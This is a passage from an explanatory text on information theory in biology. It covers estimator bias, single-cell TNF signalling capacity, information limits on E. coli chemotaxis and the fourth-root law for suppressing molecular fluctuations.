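Shuffling doesn't always work. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data* (2019) warns that it may fail when the two variables are summaries of much more complex data, because some dependence can survive the shuffle. *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics* (2025) estimates information rates in neurons with a method for which shuffling is useless, because it overestimates the bias. For weakly correlated recordings, *Estimating Information-Theoretic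 Quantities* (2015) recommends an estimator that adds and subtracts shuffled terms, which removes much of the bias and makes the results only slightly more variable.

The choice of ranges, or bins, also changes the estimate. Suppose a thermometer with Gaussian noise provides 1 bit of information about a Gaussian temperature. If the investigator records only whether the temperature and the reading are each above or below average, the two agree five times in six, and the information falls to 0.35 bits. Ten bins for each variable would preserve more of the information but bring back the bias. An estimate from coarse bins is therefore a safe lower limit if the sample is large, while one from fine bins can be too high or too low.

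### How many bits does a single cell transmit?

Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, measured how well a cell's response distinguishes different strengths of a signal. They exposed mouse cells to various concentrations of tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that triggers inflammation. Thirty minutes later, they stained the cells and measured how much NF-κB, a protein that switches genes on, had entered each nucleus. D is the TNF concentration and R is the amount of NF-κB in the nucleus.

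Cheong and colleagues used thousands of cells to estimate the distribution of responses to each TNF concentration, then found the mixture of concentrations that maximized the mutual information I(D;R). The maximum was 0.92 bits, enough to distinguish 2^0.92 ≈ 1.9 concentrations. The best mixture consisted mainly of low and high concentrations, so a single cell's response reliably indicates little more than whether TNF is present.

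| Response | Maximum information about TNF, bits |
|---|---|
| NF-κB in one cell after 30 minutes | 0.92 |
| ATF-2, another gene-switching protein, in one cell | 0.85 |
| NF-κB and ATF-2 together in one cell | 1.05 |
| NF-κB activity in one cell, added up over about 10 hours | 1.64 |
| Average NF-κB in a group of 14 cells | 1.8 |

Measuring both proteins gives little more information than measuring one. Cheong and colleagues' model would predict 1.27 bits for the pair if the noise in each protein were independent. A model in which both proteins depend on a shared noisy stage predicts 1.03 bits, close to the measured 1.05. They identify this stage with the TNF receptors and estimate that it passes at most 1.26 bits, however many proteins respond to it. *Modeling heterogeneous signaling dynamics of macrophages reveals principles of information transmission*, which fits a detailed model to newer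 single-cell data, also finds that the main sources of noise are at the receptors. A group of cells can transmit more information because each cell has its own receptors and much of their noise averages out.

Cheong and colleagues also tested the effect of negative feedback by comparing normal cells with cells that lacked A20, a protein that inhibits the TNF receptors. For Gaussian responses, the information is

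½ log₂ (variance of all responses / variance due to noise)

so reducing both variances by the same factor leaves it unchanged. At 30 minutes, A20 reduced noise and increased the information. At 4 hours it still reduced noise, but it weakened the strongest responses so much that the information fell. Negative feedback can therefore make a molecule's level steadier while making it a worse sensor.

One measurement per cell also misses information in the timing of the response. *Accurate information transmission through dynamic biochemical signaling networks* (Selimkhanov, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements of three signalling pathways, including NF-κB, in 910,121 living cells. Measurements at a single time gave less than 1 bit of information about the signal in every pathway, but a series of measurements from the same cell gave significantly more. Some of the apparent noise is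 a lasting difference between cells, such as a larger amount of some enzyme. In a simulation where only one enzyme varied between cells, the responses to two signal strengths overlapped at each of two times, but combining the two measurements separated them.

Selimkhanov and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds because experimental errors add variation. They also note that cells may not use all the information, so what an observer can infer from a cell's response is a different quantity from what the cell's machinery acts on.

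Neither study tests a limit on regulation, because the experimenters set the signal, the cells' responses did not change it, and nobody measured whether cells with more information kept anything steadier. Ashby's law would apply if the cells had to keep some outcome steady. For example, if eight equally likely TNF concentrations each needed a different response, and a cell had 0.92 bits of information about the concentration, at least 2.08 bits of uncertainty would remain in the outcome without buffering. A cell that only has to detect an infection may never need so many different responses.

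### Climbing speed and the information behind it

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured both information and performance. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that turn it in a largely random direction. As it swims, it compares the present concentration of a chemical with recent concentrations. If the concentration is rising, it tends to delay its next tumble, so runs towards the food last longer. The measure of performance is drift speed, the bacterium's average speed up the concentration gradient.

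Using rate-distortion theory, Mattingly and colleagues derived the highest drift speed possible with a given rate of information:

drift speed / swimming speed ≤ F × √[ln 2 × (bits per second) / (12 D_r)]

Here D_r measures how quickly random motion turns a swimming cell off course, and F depends on how the cell tumbles and is 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, doubling the maximum climbing speed takes four times as much information. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a cell to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

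Mattingly and colleagues used the rate of transfer entropy from changes in chemical concentration to the cell's behaviour. Ordinary mutual information would be misleading because a cell's own swimming causes the changes in concentration it meets, so its behaviour would share information with those changes even if it couldn't sense chemicals.

Every later stage depends on the kinase, an enzyme that relays the signal from the receptors, so the information in its activity limits what can reach the motors. To estimate this rate, Mattingly and colleagues combined three measurements:

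- the paths of freely swimming cells, which show what concentration changes a cell meets;
- the kinase's response to small steps up and down in concentration, in 442 immobilised cells;
- the kinase's random fluctuations at constant concentration, in 262 immobilised cells.

The information rate was 0.22 × g² bits per second, where g is the relative change in concentration per millimetre. In the steepest gradient tested, g was 0.4, which gives 0.035 bits per second and about the same per run. That much information about whether the concentration is rising allows a correct guess at most 61% of the time.

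They then tracked swimming cells for more than 100,000 seconds in total in each gradient. The drift speed was 4.3 × g micrometres per second, or 1.7 at the steepest gradient. This was 66% of the maximum possible with the information available, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The percentage is the same in every gradient because the drift speed and its maximum are both proportional to g. An ideal cell could reach the same speed with 0.66² = 44% of the information.

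This experiment comes much closer to testing a limit on control than the TNF studies do, because it measures information and performance separately. The laboratory versions of Szilard's engine similarly compared information with work instead of speed. A drift speed above the maximum would have shown that the model of swimming or the estimate of information was wrong, not that the mathematics was. But the estimate combines typical values from different cells and applies only to shallow gradients. It also doesn't show how much information is lost between the kinase and the motors.

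Nakamura, Fukuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System*, studied the motors directly. An *E. coli* cell has several motors, all controlled by the same internal signal, and each turns clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers analysed recordings from earlier experiments, in which beads attached to two motors in one cell showed which way each was turning. The more often the motors agree beyond chance, the more information each must carry about their shared signal, so the method doesn't require measuring the signal. For example, if each motor spent half its time turning each way and the two agreed 80% of the time, their formulas would put the information between 0.43 and 0.87 bits.

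In three normal cells, the lower bounds on the information shared by two motors were between 0.1 and 0.4 bits, and the upper bounds were between 0.5 and 0.8. In three mutant cells with a damaged signalling pathway, the upper bound fell below 0.2 bits, so most of the shared information in normal cells comes from that pathway. In a model that Nakamura and colleagues fitted to the 2021 measurements, the sensors provide at most about 0.04 bits in shallow gradients and about 0.4 bits in steep ones. The link to the motors is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck in shallow gradients, though it could become one in steep gradients. The recordings do not show how well the cells climbed, and the information shared by the motors concerns anything that affects both motors, not only the gradient.

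### How close do bacteria come to the physical limit?

A cell may use its information well but still collect very little of it. Molecules reach its receptors at random. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that this randomness sets a physical limit on sensing and that bacteria come close to that limit.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, compared *E. coli* with an ideal cell that registers every molecule that reaches its receptors. At a concentration of one micromole per litre, they estimate that about 120,000 molecules of the amino acid aspartate reach the receptors each second. Chance alone makes this number vary by about 0.3%. A cell that swims for one second straight up a gradient with g = 0.1 covers about 20 micrometres, over which the concentration rises by only 0.2%. Even the ideal cell would therefore often misjudge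 a single run.

In real cells in very shallow gradients, the kinase carried at most about 1.4% of the information in the arrivals of molecules, and less at concentrations ten times higher or lower. The proportion rose to about 10% at g = 0.4, mainly because the ideal cell gains little more from a stronger signal once it has a good estimate. Cells at the 95th percentile may come about five times closer to the limit than typical cells, if swimming and sensing vary independently from cell to cell. Fluctuations inside the cell, rather than the random arrivals, account for most of the loss.

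The 66% figure compares a cell's speed with the best possible speed for the information in its kinase, while the 1.4% figure compares that information with the information in the arrivals. The two studies also measure information differently, since the later one includes only the kinase's information about the present change in concentration, not about past changes.

Mattingly and colleagues trace Berg and Purcell's conclusion to the assumption that a cell must judge each run reliably. Progress builds up over many runs, so a small bias in the odds is enough. In simulations, both ideal and realistic cells climbed a gradient whose signal was far below Berg and Purcell's threshold. A 2019 study had placed a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues argue that the study's model let cells average over only 0.1 seconds, when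 the signal lasts about 0.45 seconds. Because the limit depends on the cube of this time, the correction puts the bacterium about 90 times further from the limit.

The simulated ideal cells also climbed a few times faster than realistic ones, according to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026). The square-root rule predicts a gain of this size, because ten times the information allows about three times the speed. Endres points out that this work relies mainly on information theory rather than on independent simulations of the cell's chemistry.

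In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that a cell with little information about a chemical gradient can still climb it well. What *E. coli* senses affects only the length of its next run after a tumble, not the direction. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel on average. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is large enough to choose its direction by comparing the concentrations on its two sides, so its errors send it the wrong way. Its accuracy depends closely on the signal-to-noise ratio, whereas the drift speed of *E. coli* hardly depends on the background concentration over wide ranges.

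Endres's cancellation assumes that the strength of the cell's response doesn't change with the noise. The limit in the 2021 study allows the cell to use the best response for the information it has. A cell with a clearer signal could respond more strongly, because it would react less often to noise, and so climb faster. Endres is right that noise need not slow a given cell much, but this doesn't show that better information would be useless. Experiments that add different kinds of noise and measure the drift, as Endres proposes, would help settle how much noise slows cells down.

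### The fourth-root law

Cells also have to regulate the numbers of their own molecules. Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010), in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, asked how steady such a number can be when the cell detects it only through random chemical events. Suppose a cell contains an average of N₁ molecules of one kind. Each molecule disappears at a random time, and the cell makes new ones. If nothing regulates production, the variance of their number is also N₁.

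Suppose that these molecules trigger the production of signal molecules at a rate proportional to their number. Let N₂ be the average number of signal molecules made during one lifetime of a regulated molecule. An imaginary controller has the exact time each signal molecule appeared and can adjust production of the regulated molecules in any way. Let y be the variance under this control divided by the variance without it.

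1. If the signals can carry at most C nats of information per lifetime, then y ≥ 1/(1 + C). A controller can't correct fluctuations that it doesn't know about.
2. Signals carry information only because their rate changes with the number of regulated molecules. The steadier that number, the less the rate changes, and C is at most (N₂/N₁)y.
3. Together, these give y ≥ 1/[1 + (N₂/N₁)y], and solving for y gives

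y ≥ 2 / [1 + √(1 + 4N₂/N₁)]

Step 2 is a chemical version of Ashby's puzzle about thermostats, in which the better the regulation is, the less information the regulator gets. When signals are plentiful, y falls with the square root of N₂, so the standard deviation falls only with the fourth root. The table shows the limit for an average of 100 molecules.

| Signal molecules made for each regulated molecule | Smallest possible standard deviation, molecules |
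|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

Halving the standard deviation takes about 16 times as many signals, and a tenfold reduction takes about 10,000 times as many. Halving the error in an average of independent readings of a fixed quantity takes only four times as many readings. In the regulator, old signals lose their value because the number of molecules keeps changing.

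Passing the signal through several kinds of molecule makes control harder, because each stage loses information. Lestas and colleagues calculate that a chain of five stages needs at least 25 times as many events in total as a single stage to allow the same control. Signal molecules produced in bursts are also less useful, because each burst counts as only one event.

The fourth-root law depends on how the signal represents the number of molecules. Parag and Vinnicombe describe the limit as tight when the signalling rate is proportional to that number, as in the table, while the limit for more general signals is loose. Later theory has identified other trade-offs. *Using stationary information flows to prove kinetic uncertainty relations* (2025) proves for a broad class of networks that making one component steadier requires another to fluctuate more. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental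 trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, show that beyond some limit, feedback can reduce internal noise only if the network becomes less sensitive or slower to respond.

The main biological evidence in Lestas and colleagues comes from plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. If a cell contains too few copies when it divides, one daughter cell may receive none, so plasmids need to keep their numbers steady. The plasmid ColE1 produces a short-lived RNA molecule that blocks copying. It makes this molecule about ten times a second, or tens of thousands of times per cell cycle, and the RNA acts directly, without the cell first having to make a protein. The theory would lead us to expect both features in a regulator under strong pressure to be accurate. They do not show how close the plasmid comes to the limit, which would require measuring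 the signalling rate and the variation in copy number under the same conditions.
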